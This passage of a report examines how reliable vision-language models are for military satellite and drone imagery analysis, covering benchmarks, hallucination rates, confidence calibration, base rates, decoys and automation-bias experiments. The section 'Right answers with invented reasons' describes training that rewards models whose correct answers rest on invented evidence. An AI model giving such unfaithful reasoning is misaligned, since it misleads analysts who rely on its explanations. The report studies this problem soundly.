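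Scores for written descriptions are even less informative. Lai and colleagues measured how closely each description matched a reference text in meaning, and nearly every model scored between 80 and 91 percent. DeepSeek-OCR, a model built for reading documents, averaged 5 percent across all tasks but scored 89 percent for its descriptions. A fluent paragraph about a vehicle park may therefore score well even if the model can't answer simple questions about the site.

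The multiple-choice questions are probably easier than an analyst's real problem. Lai and colleagues used another model to rank candidate wrong answers by how well they matched the image, then took options from the middle of the ranking. This removed absurd options, but it also removed many of those easiest to confuse with the correct answer. For example, if "crane" were the best-matching wrong answer for a picture of a launcher, this method might well exclude it.

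RRS-10K also tests models on images with random patches covered. GPT-4o scored 82 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 61 percent. Random patches are a weak substitute for camouflage, because soldiers put netting over the parts that matter. The benchmark has no task on decoys or battle damage. It also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether 71 percent is better or worse than a trained imagery analyst would score on the same questions.

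### Reasoning about what a scene means

Analysts also explain what they see and judge what may happen next, such as whether a unit is preparing to leave its garrison. *VLRS-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reasoning on civilian images from ten public datasets. One of them, xView2, was made for assessing building damage after disasters, the closest any of these tests comes to battle damage.

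The 2,000 questions average 130 words, and some come with up to eight images of the same place taken at different times. They ask why a scene looks as it does, what someone should do about it (where to put a facility, for example) and how it will change. GPT-5-chat wrote more than 6,500 candidate questions. Automatic checks by several models cut these to 2,694, and nine experts with doctoral-level training removed another 694.

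GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.458 out of 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.436, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B 0.394 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.350. Newer models have since appeared and may do better. The main results include no human score.

Scoring is strict on questions with eight options and several correct answers, where a model gets half a point for an incomplete selection and nothing if it selects any wrong option. GPT-5.4's score of 0.458 therefore does not mean that it got 46 percent of the questions right. Averaged across models, scores were 17 percent on the questions with several correct answers, 9 percent on fill-in-the-blank questions and 53 percent on questions with one correct answer out of five.

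The true-or-false result is harder to explain away. Models averaged 47.5 percent, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

The questions may be hard partly because of how Luo and colleagues made them. GPT-5-chat could draw on elevation data, near-infrared images and expert maps of what was in each scene, while the tested models saw only the ordinary colour images. The experts checked that answers had visual support, but some questions may still depend on details that are hard to recover from colour alone. An intelligence analyst would want the model to recognise such a question and lower its confidence, but the benchmark scores only the answer.

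### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes. It works at night and through cloud, so it may provide the only picture of the vehicle park when a commander needs one. But brightness in a radar image depends on how strongly a surface reflects microwaves back to the sensor. The images also have geometric distortions and a grainy noise called speckle, and people need training to read them.

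Models trained on ordinary photographs can fail badly on these images. In one example from *SARLANG-1M* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the older model LLaVA-1.5 described a radar image of a residential area as a person's hand. In another, it recognised water in an ordinary photograph but missed it in the radar image of the same place. Few analysts would believe that a residential area was a hand, but mistaking a crane for a launcher would be more dangerous because the error is plausible.

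SARLANG-1M is a dataset meant to give VLMs the training on radar images that they lack. It pairs 118,331 radar images from more than 59 cities with over a million captions, questions and answers. Wei and colleagues tested ten VLMs and found that further training on this data improved them considerably. They report a 40.22% increase in accuracy on questions, using GPT-4 to mark the answers, and say that the trained models performed comparably to human experts.

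Models such as GPT-4o wrote many of the captions for the radar images by describing ordinary photographs that matched them. Reviewers removed statements that radar could not support, such as the colour of a roof, but any they missed would train a model to hallucinate.

### How often models hallucinate

Two benchmarks count the hallucinations models produce when interpreting overhead imagery, but they define hallucination differently. RSHBench, built by Liu and colleagues, has 371 questions, and each model must write out its reasoning before answering. A response counts as hallucinated if any statement in the reasoning or the answer lacks support in the image. A response with an invented detail therefore counts even if its final answer is right, while a wrong answer is not automatically a hallucination.

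Three other models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) decide by majority vote whether each response contains a hallucination. By this measure, GPT-4o hallucinated in 47 percent of its responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 49 percent, Claude 3.7 in 56 percent and the small Qwen3-VL-4B in 61 percent. All of these models are now old.

Most errors were about what the image showed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent of responses reported the wrong objects or objects that weren't there, 32 percent got an attribute such as colour or number wrong, and 15 percent misplaced something, though one response could contain several kinds of error. Faulty reasoning appeared in 27 percent, often alongside a factual error, and Liu and colleagues think that misreading the image early on tends to cause mistakes in later steps. In 15 percent, the model gave something a role or function that can't be determined from the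 image. An example would be saying that trucks are there to support a launch when the image shows only trucks.

Of the three judges, GPT-5.2 matched the human verdict on 95 of the 100 responses that people also marked, Qwen3-Max on 75 and Gemini 3 Pro on 67. The two weaker judges can outvote GPT-5.2, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The rates also depend on how much the tested model writes, since every extra sentence is another chance to be wrong. That may be why LLaVA-1.5, a small and much weaker model, had nearly the same rate as GPT-4o.

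RSHallu, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, has 2,023 questions. It covers errors about objects and errors about the image as a whole, such as its sensor, its resolution or the kind of place it shows. Many questions contain a false premise, such as asking where the ship is when there is no ship. Experts marked 300 answers from each of seven older models, giving half a point when they couldn't tell. The "hallucination-free" scores ranged from 36 percent for LHRS-Bot, a model specialised in overhead images, to 69 percent for mPLUG-Owl3, a general model. Every model scored lowest or second-lowest on object attributes.

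Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model to detect hallucinations without being given the right answer, as an agency would have to in real use. It was too lenient, scoring all seven models 6 to 24 points higher than the experts did, although it marked the full set of questions and the experts marked only a sample. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, was a better judge, at least on civilian scenes and when given the reference answer. But Hurtado's idea of having a second model check the first one's detections at NGA would depend on how well the second model performs without a reference answer.

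### How far the remedies go

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. Zhou and colleagues told models that the question might mention things that were not in the image, which raised Qwen2-VL's hallucination-free score from 70 to 75 percent. For LLaVA-1.5, they combined the warning with a request to describe the whole scene first, and the score rose from 50 to 61 percent. That is a gain of 10.8 percentage points; the paper's abstract gives 21.63 points, but that figure is the relative increase. Further training on 30,000 questions, half of them misleading, brought Qwen2-VL to 77 percent.

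Liu and colleagues instead make the model zoom in. Their method, RADAR (the name has nothing to do with radar images), works in four steps:

1. It measures which parts of the image the model attends to when asked where the relevant object is, compared with when asked to describe the scene generally.
2. If the difference is concentrated in one area, it crops the image to that area.
3. It repeats the process on the crop, this time asking about the details needed for the answer.
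4. The model answers using both the crop and the full image with the area marked. If its attention was too scattered to locate anything, it answers from the full image alone.

This cut the hallucination rate of GeoZero, a model for overhead images, from 50 to 39 percent. The reduction was about 12 points with GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-Max as the judge, but Liu and colleagues report none with Gemini 3 Pro. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose by less than two points.

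RADAR needs access to the model's internal attention, which sellers of closed models don't usually provide. An analyst can get some of the same benefit by cropping the image to the vehicle before asking about it. But an older automatic cropping method sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because it cut away context the model needed.

Even after these remedies, hallucinations remained common. At 39 percent, two responses in five still contain something that the image does not support.

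### Right answers with invented reasons

Because RSHBench scores the reasoning as well as the answer, its rates can include responses that reached the right answer. In *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blame correct answers backed by invented evidence on a common training method that rewards a model when its final answer is right. A model that invents its evidence and then answers correctly gets the same reward as one that examined the image properly, so training does little to discourage the invention. In one of their examples, a model describes a swing-like structure with a triangular roof that is not in the image.

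Their alternative, FaithRS, adds a second model that checks for hallucinations during training. If the answer is right but the reasoning is unsupported, the first model must rewrite the reasoning and keep the answer. If both are bad, it rewrites both. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 11.6 points for the smallest model they trained and by 3.3 points for the largest, but the largest model's accuracy on one of the four fell from 62 to 58 percent.

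Tests of a model's confidence normally check only its answer, so they miss errors in its explanation. Suppose a model outputs "missile launcher, 90%, because a crew is raising the launch tube", and the vehicle is a launcher but there is no crew. The answer counts as correct, which improves the model's accuracy and calibration scores, but the invented crew may lead an analyst to report that the unit is about to fire.

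### Missing measurements of confidence

The scores from RRS-10K, VLRS-Bench, RSHBench and RSHallu don't account for a model's confidence, so they can't show whether the tested models are calibrated on overhead images. EarthRecord, the test on decades of satellite data, recorded confidence, but its models seldom viewed images.

Models tested on RSHBench are told to say when an image doesn't show enough to answer a question. But the benchmark's main result is the hallucination rate, which doesn't measure whether models abstain only when they should. A model that declined every question could get a perfect score of zero without answering anything.

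A basic calibration test would not be hard to add, because RRS-10K already has thousands of multiple-choice questions with known answers. A tester could ask the model how confident it is in each answer and compare its confidence with its accuracy. For the launcher under netting, the test would also need images of camouflaged vehicles and decoys whose identities had been confirmed on the ground, along with the cranes and fuel trucks that RRS-10K's filter tends to leave out. Armed forces could photograph their own equipment, though they would have good reasons not to publish the results.

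## Methods for correcting a model's confidence, and the effect of base rates

An agency with a large set of labelled military images could measure how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy and adjust the confidence to match. Most correction methods work well only on images that resemble the labelled ones. Rare objects cause a separate problem. If only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, most of a good model's launcher identifications can be wrong.

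### Temperature scaling

Before a model chooses a label or a word, it gives each option a raw score *z*, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number *T*, the temperature, before the conversion:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The tester runs the model on labelled images held out from training and finds the temperature *T* that minimises the average −log *p* of the correct labels. Suppose the logits are 4 for "launcher", 2 for "crane" and 1 for "fuel truck". With *T* = 1, the probabilities are 84, 11 and 4 percent. With *T* = 2, they become 63, 23 and 14 percent. A temperature below 1 makes the model more confident. The ranking of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

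Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that temperature scaling, which corrects a model's confidence using a single number, worked surprisingly well on most of the image and document datasets they tried. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) reports that it also worked on models that combine images and text, especially those that were initially poorly calibrated.

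A temperature fitted on clear images can worsen calibration on degraded ones. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small VLMs on 100 photographs of food and on degraded versions of them. On clean images, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was about 90% and its accuracy was 99%. Because the model was underconfident, the fitted temperature of 0.5 raised its confidence, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe simulated darkness, its stated confidence was still 87%, but its accuracy was only 22%. The same temperature raised its confidence to about 98%, and the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

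The best evidence on satellite images comes from image classifiers, which are neither VLMs nor object detectors. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 classifiers on four datasets in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026). They fitted temperatures on 400 clear images per dataset, then added simulated cloud. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84 to 34 percent. For classifiers built on models pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it.

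Two other methods did little better. Averaging five separately trained classifiers helped somewhat at that cloud level but left large errors. A Gaussian process, which is a probabilistic classifier, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Lehmann and colleagues also checked 152 papers that introduced models for satellite and aerial imagery, and none reported a measure of calibration.

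### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The usual procedure, which *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies to VLMs, works roughly like this for vehicles:

1. The tester chooses an acceptable error rate α, say 10 percent, and collects *n* labelled images, say 99.
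2. For each image, the tester records the probability that the model gave to the right label.
3. The tester sorts these probabilities and takes the one at position α(*n* + 1) from the bottom, here the tenth-lowest, as a cutoff. Suppose it is 0.15.
4. For a new image, the software lists every label to which the model gives at least 0.15.

If the model gives 0.62 to "launcher", 0.25 to "crane", 0.08 to "fuel truck" and 0.05 to everything else, the set is launcher and crane. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) states the guarantee, where *Y* is the right label and *C*(*X*) is the set for image *X*:

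$$P\bigl[Y\in C(X)\bigr]\ge 1-\alpha$$

A set with two labels is useful to an analyst who has to weigh alternatives, because it shows that the object could be a crane. The coverage guarantee holds even for a bad model, but that model's sets might include every type of vehicle the army owns. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't by itself make the sets small.

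The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled images and the new image is equally likely, so the new image does not differ systematically from the others. The guarantee does not hold if an agency sets the cutoff using summer images of its own training areas and then applies it to images of a foreign garrison in winter.

The 90 percent is also an average over all images. If one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the software could leave "launcher" out of the set for every real launcher and still reach 90 percent, as long as it included the correct label for 91 percent of the other vehicles. *Conformal Prediction and MLLM aided Uncertainty Quantification in Scene Graph Generation* (2025) uses a stronger version that controls the error rate within each class. The tester would compute the cutoff for launchers from images of launchers alone, and would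 need at least nine such images for a 10 percent error rate. With fewer, the software would have to include "launcher" in every set.

No version of conformal prediction can guarantee 90 percent coverage for each individual vehicle. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026), in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, call this a well-known limit of the method. They tried to get closer to such a guarantee by giving more weight to labelled images that resemble the new one. This made the prediction sets smaller on ordinary photographs, but the guarantee still holds only on average. An analyst therefore can't translate "90 percent coverage" into "very likely" for a particular vehicle.

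### Agreement between repeated answers

An agency with few labelled images might estimate a model's confidence from how often its repeated answers agree. Semantic entropy groups these answers by meaning, so that "missile launcher" and "transporter erector launcher" count as the same answer, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In *Unveiling Uncertainty*, models generally became less certain as the researchers added noise to the images, which is what an analyst would want when haze obscures an image.

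*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement to calibrate text models without labelled answers. When the calibration and test questions were in different groups of languages, the method had an ECE of 0.08, against 0.14 for token probabilities. The Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14. The method's formal guarantee does not hold under this kind of shift, so the result is only an empirical finding for these datasets.

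### Abstention thresholds

Software can pass an image to a person whenever the model's confidence is too low. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If *p* is the probability that the identification is right, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. The software should therefore accept the answer only when

$$p>1-\frac{\text{cost of a human check}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

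If a false launcher report costs twenty times as much as an analyst's check, the threshold for accepting an answer without a check is 95 percent. This threshold applies to the real probability that the answer is right. If answers the model gives with 95 percent confidence are right only 74 percent of the time, accepting one costs on average about five times as much as checking it.

For small models, the choice of confidence measure matters a great deal. Ferdous found that Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% under every condition, and its AUROC was usually close to 0.5, no better than chance. The average token probability from the same answers did much better, with an AUROC of 0.91 under strong glare, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence, and 0.92 in moderate darkness, compared with 0.61. These two comparisons are based on only 13 and 8 wrong answers, respectively,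 so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The other model, SmolVLM, mostly failed to give a confidence figure when prompted for one.

In severe darkness even token probability was of little use, with an AUROC of 0.62 and a confidence interval that included chance. Lehmann and colleagues found the same weakness in their satellite classifiers. Setting aside the least confident 10 percent of answers improved accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank to nothing as the simulated cloud thickened. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before running the model. For the vehicle park, software could reject any image with too much cloud or too low a resolution, using fixed limits that apply whatever the model's confidence.

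The prompt also affects how often a model abstains. *Unveiling Uncertainty* includes a test of GPT-4o, an older model, on 1,000 questions about news pictures from after its release. The model abstained on 6 percent of the questions, and on 70 percent when the prompt invited it to say that it didn't know.

### Prompting in two stages

Xuan and colleagues tried to improve a model's stated confidence without labelled data or access to the model's internals. They first prompt the model to describe the image in detail and give its confidence in the description. They then prompt it to answer the question and give a final confidence that takes the first figure into account.

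Tests of this method used the picture versions of questions about mathematics, games, science and algorithms. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.431 to 0.365 and accuracy rose from 54 to 57 percent. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the ECE fell from 0.467 to 0.424. A simpler technique, asking the model to reconsider its confidence after answering, lowered the ECE to 0.402 for the 72B model and 0.436 for the 7B model. On the games questions, the simpler technique gave the lower ECE for both models.

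An ECE of 0.365 is still very bad. Both models are old, and better-calibrated ones may gain less from the method. But the first prompt is also useful because it gives the analyst a description to check against the image before the model labels the object a "launcher".

### Training on seeing and reasoning separately

Developers can also train a model to state better confidence. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, start from the fact that a model can go wrong by misreading the image or by reasoning badly about what it read correctly. Their model describes the image, reasons, answers and then gives a separate confidence for the visual part, *v*, and the reasoning part, *r*. The software combines them with a harmonic mean:

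$$\Phi=\frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

This keeps the result closer to the lower figure. If the model is 30% confident in what it saw and 90% confident in its reasoning, the combined confidence is 45%, compared with 60% for an ordinary average.

During training the model answers each question several times, and the software rewards some answers more than others. Leaving out the weights on each term, the reward is

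$$R=y-(\Phi-y)^2-(v-s)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is an estimate of how well the model saw the image. Nobody had labelled the descriptions as right or wrong, so Xiao and colleagues estimated *s* from the model itself. They covered a random 80 percent of the image and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. They combined this change with a measure of how concentrated the probabilities were on a few words.

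Across thirteen benchmarks, average ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and from 0.401 to 0.071 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's accuracy also rose from 52 to 73 percent, which by itself would have reduced its overconfidence. An earlier training method that uses a single confidence figure achieved an ECE of 0.167 on the smaller model. Splitting that figure in two, without the estimate *s*, lowered ECE only to 0.164, so most of the further gain came from training the visual confidence directly.

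Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from one set of mathematics problems. The trained model's average confidence dropped from 83% to 22%, while the untrained model's dropped only from 93% to 70%.

The weak point for intelligence work is *s*, which measures whether the model relies on the image and is confident in its wording. A model fooled by a good decoy would score highly on both. Even on ordinary images, *s* only partly matched another model's judgments of whether descriptions were correct (AUROC 0.746).

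### Training on blurred objects

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, train a model to lower its confidence when the relevant object is hard to make out. Their software finds the object the question is about and adds noise only to that part of the image. The confidence label falls linearly from 100% with no noise to 0% with the maximum noise. The model first learns to output these labels. A second round of training makes it more likely to output the right label than its opposite, for example 80% rather than 20%.

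The gains varied widely. On a test of whether named objects appear in photographs, Phi-3.5-Vision's ECE fell from 0.180 to 0.095, while Qwen2-VL's fell only from 0.412 to 0.405. Adding noise to the whole image didn't help, which suggests that the model has to learn which part of the picture matters. That seems promising for vehicles under netting, since soldiers also cover particular parts of a vehicle. But Zhao and colleagues assume the labels rather than setting them from measured accuracy, and half the maximum noise doesn't necessarily leave a model with a 50 percent chance of being right.

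### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, the September 2026 study that found stated confidence to depend very little on what a model has written, compared Qwen3-VL models before and after VL-Calibration training. Analysts may therefore be unable to rely on VL-Calibration's separate confidence figures, which seem to show whether the doubt is about the image or the reasoning.

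In one experiment, the researchers replaced the model's description of the image with a different one and kept everything else the same. For the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, about 40 percent of these swaps hardly changed the spread of confidence figures, compared with between 82 and 90 percent after training. Swapping the reasoning had more effect, but training also raised the share of these swaps that hardly changed the spread, from around 20 percent to between 34 and 48 percent.

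Another experiment hid the whole written response from the model when it gave its confidence. The untrained model became 4 points less confident on average, as one would hope, but the trained model became about 1 point more confident. The larger trained model did the same on nine of ten benchmarks. Its ECE had fallen from 0.402 to 0.081, so a standard calibration test would have shown only an improvement.

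Expressions of doubt in the models' output made little difference to their confidence. When the untrained model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence moved by no more than 2 points in 79 percent of cases. The trained model's confidence moved more often, but not consistently downwards. A further test compared the models' confidence in pairs of responses, one sound and one with a single planted error. Confidence changed least when the error was in the description of the image.

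Despite these results, the trained confidence has some value, because it separated right answers from wrong ones much better than before. The smaller model's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.76. When the researchers hid the text, the model still had the image and the question, and it may have estimated from those how likely it was to be right. That would also explain why confidence collapsed when Xiao and colleagues removed the images. Most of the questions were mathematical and the models were small, so a frontier model analyzing images of vehicles might behave differently.

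If a model describes four axles and a launch tube and then gives a confidence of 90%, that figure may have little to do with either feature. An analyst who finds that the tube isn't there should discard the confidence figure along with the description.

### What a flag means when launchers are rare

Suppose a model flags 90 percent of launchers and 5 percent of other vehicles. An agency tests it on 1,000 vehicles, half of them launchers. The model flags 450 launchers and 25 other vehicles, so 94.7 percent of its flags are correct. In ICD 203's terms, a flagged vehicle is "very likely" a launcher.

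The agency then runs the model on 10,000 vehicles in the field, of which 100 are launchers. The model flags 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles. A flag is now right 15.4 percent of the time, so a flagged vehicle is "very unlikely" to be a launcher. Only the base rate has changed, since the model and its error rates are the same as before.

The correction is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

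$$\text{odds after the flag}=\text{odds before the flag}\times\frac{\text{share of launchers flagged}}{\text{share of other vehicles flagged}}$$

The last term, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. With one launcher in a hundred vehicles, the odds before the flag are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, which is a probability of 18 / (18 + 99), or 15.4 percent, the same result as the count.

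If a model's confidence figure was well calibrated in testing, an agency can also correct it directly by multiplying the odds it implies by the field odds divided by the test odds. A confidence of 94.7 percent implies odds of 18 to 1. With test odds of 1 to 1 and field odds of 1 to 99, the corrected odds are again 18 to 99.

The base rate alone can move the same flag through most of the ICD 203 scale:

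| Launchers among the vehicles | Chance that a flag is right | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% | very likely |
| 1 in 10 | 66.7% | likely |
| 1 in 20 | 48.6% | roughly even chance |
| 1 in 50 | 26.9% | unlikely |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% | very unlikely |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | almost no chance |

Temperature scaling can't correct for a new base rate. It multiplies the log odds by a positive number, so with two options, a probability above 50 percent stays above 50 percent. A new base rate requires adding a constant to the log odds. If the base rate falls from 50 percent to 1 in 100, that constant is ln(1/99), or about −4.6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes an older method, Platt scaling, that fits both a multiplier and a constant.

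*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal signals of video-language models to detect when a model had seen enough of a video to answer. On a new benchmark, the classifier was right 14 percent of the time with its old threshold and 87 percent with one chosen for the new data. Its ECE rose from between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data to 0.81 on the new benchmark. Recalibrating helped only where the base rate had changed, and it slightly reduced accuracy elsewhere.

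### Who would supply the base rate

A model's developer can't know how many launchers are in a particular garrison. The analysts who keep the order of battle, the record of an enemy's units and equipment, are the natural source for that estimate. If they believe the unit has four launchers among its forty vehicles, the base rate is 1 in 10. For a search along 500 kilometres of road, the base rate might be 1 in 10,000, and then only about 1 in 550 flags would be correct.

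The base rate also has to describe the vehicles the model examines. If an analyst submits only long vehicles with four axles, launchers will be more common among them than in the whole park. But the model will also mistake a larger share of the other vehicles for launchers, because they look more like launchers than most vehicles in the park do. The 5 percent from the original test no longer applies, so the agency needs a new test on long vehicles.

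These base-rate estimates are often uncertain by a factor of five or more. If the order-of-battle analysts can say only that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 20 vehicles are launchers, a flag is right between 15 and 49 percent of the time. An honest report would give that range and state the base rate as an assumption, as ICD 203 requires when a judgment depends on an assumption. A flag can still be useful at 15 percent because it makes a launcher about fifteen times as probable as before, which may be a good reason to order another image.

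It is tempting to estimate the base rate from the model's own flags. If 5.85 percent of vehicles get a flag, the error rates imply that 1 percent are launchers:

$$\frac{0.0585-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.01$$

This works only if the error rates are exact. If the model wrongly flags 6 percent of other vehicles in the field, the same calculation gives 2.2 percent, more than double the true 1 percent. *Have I Seen Enough?* identifies a similar problem, because this kind of estimate depends on the number of flags at a threshold that no longer works. The dependable alternative is to have people check a random sample of vehicles, including unflagged ones. If one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten launchers.

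An analyst could instead write the base rate into a VLM's prompt. But then nobody would know whether a stated confidence of 90% already takes it into account, and applying the odds formula afterwards might count it twice. It is safer to leave the base rate out of the prompt, measure the model's error rates without it, and then apply the formula.

### Why deception breaks the guarantees

All these corrections assume that the new vehicles come from the same kind of source as the tested ones, or differ only in how common launchers are. This assumption can fail when an enemy builds decoys and hides launchers, because the enemy is then choosing what the camera sees to make the model wrong.

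Suppose that 1,000 vehicles in an area include 10 launchers under netting and 20 decoys in the open, and the other 970 are ordinary vehicles. The model now flags only half of the launchers, but it flags 90 percent of the decoys, the same share as for real launchers in the original test. It flags 5 launchers, 18 decoys and about 48 ordinary vehicles, so about 7 percent of its flags are correct. The base-rate formula would still give 15.4 percent, because launchers are still 1 in 100 vehicles and the formula uses error rates from a test without netting or decoys.

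Conformal prediction fails in the same situation, because decoys placed to resemble launchers aren't exchangeable with the vehicles in the labelled images. If "decoy" isn't among the labels, the prediction set can never contain the right answer for a decoy. Adding decoys to the labelled images would help against the types the agency knows about. But an enemy who learns which vehicles the model recognises can change the decoys again, and the agency may not find out until someone inspects one on the ground.

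### Several detections of one vehicle

A drone may film the same vehicle for several minutes, and the model may flag it in many frames. If the flags were independent, the analyst could multiply the odds by 18 for each one. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, one flag would give a probability of 15.4 percent, two would give 76.6 percent and three would give 98.3 percent, which is "almost certain".

The flags aren't independent, because whatever made a crane look like a launcher in the first frame is usually still there in the second. The right multiplier for the second flag is the rate at which the model flags a launcher again after flagging it once, divided by the same rate for other vehicles. If these rates are 95 and 80 percent, the multiplier is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. The probability that the vehicle is a launcher then rises from 15.4 to 17.8 percent, which is still "very unlikely".

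An object detector and a VLM that flag the same vehicle in one image don't provide independent evidence, because they may have been trained on similar pictures and any netting over the vehicle affects both. A radar image taken on another day is better evidence, since a crane that resembles a launcher in visible light may not resemble one in radar. A decoy built with the right metal shapes could still be mistaken for a launcher in both types of image.

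To find the right multiplier, testers need several images of each labelled vehicle, taken in different frames, on different days or with different sensors. They can then count how often the model repeats a mistake on the same vehicle. A test set with one image per vehicle can't provide this count, however many vehicles it includes.

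## Experiments on how people use machine advice

A well-calibrated confidence figure is useful only if the people who see it make better decisions. In experiments, a machine's stated confidence mostly changed how often people agreed with it and did little to help them notice when it was wrong. Most of these experiments used object detectors, simpler decision aids or advice that the researchers made up, and very few involved working imagery analysts.

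### Automation bias and its opposite

If an analyst reports a missile launcher because a model mislabeled a crane, the analyst has acted on wrong advice, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call an error of commission in *What is Human in Judgment?* If the analyst overlooks a launcher under netting because the model flagged nothing, the error is one of omission. Both are forms of automation bias. In algorithm aversion, by contrast, people stick to their own judgment even though the machine has the better record.

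An agency's workflow can cause omission errors, for instance if people review only the higher-confidence detections, as Gina Hurtado proposed for NGA. Warning analysts that some flags are wrong can also cause errors, since an analyst who distrusts flags will probably reject some correct ones.

### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether this advice was right.

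People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate rose from 19 percent among people least familiar with AI to a peak of 29 percent among those with some familiarity, then fell to 22 percent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the rate at which people changed their answer by less than two percentage points.

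Switching is a good use of advice when it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Participants also averaged only 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. People who can't do a task have little reason to insist on their first answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how trained analysts would behave.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. When they counted only trials where the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the estimates were 8 percent for the cadets and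 18 percent for the comparison group.

The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The paper reports 1,592 trials for the public, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. If so, people who started with the correct answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

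The cadets switched their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials) than when testing was still under way (4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Training may explain the difference between the groups, but the cadets also did better during practice and took the survey three years later, when more people had used AI. The experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

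### Finding a launcher in radar images

The experiment closest to the vehicle park is much older and used an object detector. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) had 12 volunteers at a US Air Force base look for a Scud missile launcher in radar images. The launcher was about thirteen metres long and stood near a communications van and a truck chosen because it looked similar. Each volunteer saw 180 images twice, once plain and once with four boxes marking possible targets the software had found.

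The volunteers found the launcher 79 percent of the time with or without the boxes, but the boxes raised their average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

People found the launcher 88 percent of the time when the software boxed all three vehicles, but 71 percent of the time when all four boxes were on empty ground, partly because the launcher was unmarked. On the most cluttered ground, accuracy was 51 percent with four false boxes, compared with 63 percent for plain images. People who did find the launcher there took an average of 14.5 seconds instead of 8.6.

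Some of that drop may have occurred because images that were hard for the software were also harder for people. The 71 percent comes from the one-third of images in which the software missed every vehicle, whereas the 79 percent for plain images comes from the full set. The same caution applies to a more worrying result from the cluttered ground. When the software boxed the launcher and the similar truck there, people were right only 53 percent of the time, but their confidence averaged 4.3, compared with 3.1 for plain images.

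*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) tested 12 expert radar-image analysts from the Israeli Air Force, whereas the volunteers mentioned earlier had no operational experience with radar. A simulated detector drew rectangles around some objects, and the analysts knew in advance what share of the rectangles marked real targets. They also worked on matching sets of images without the detector.

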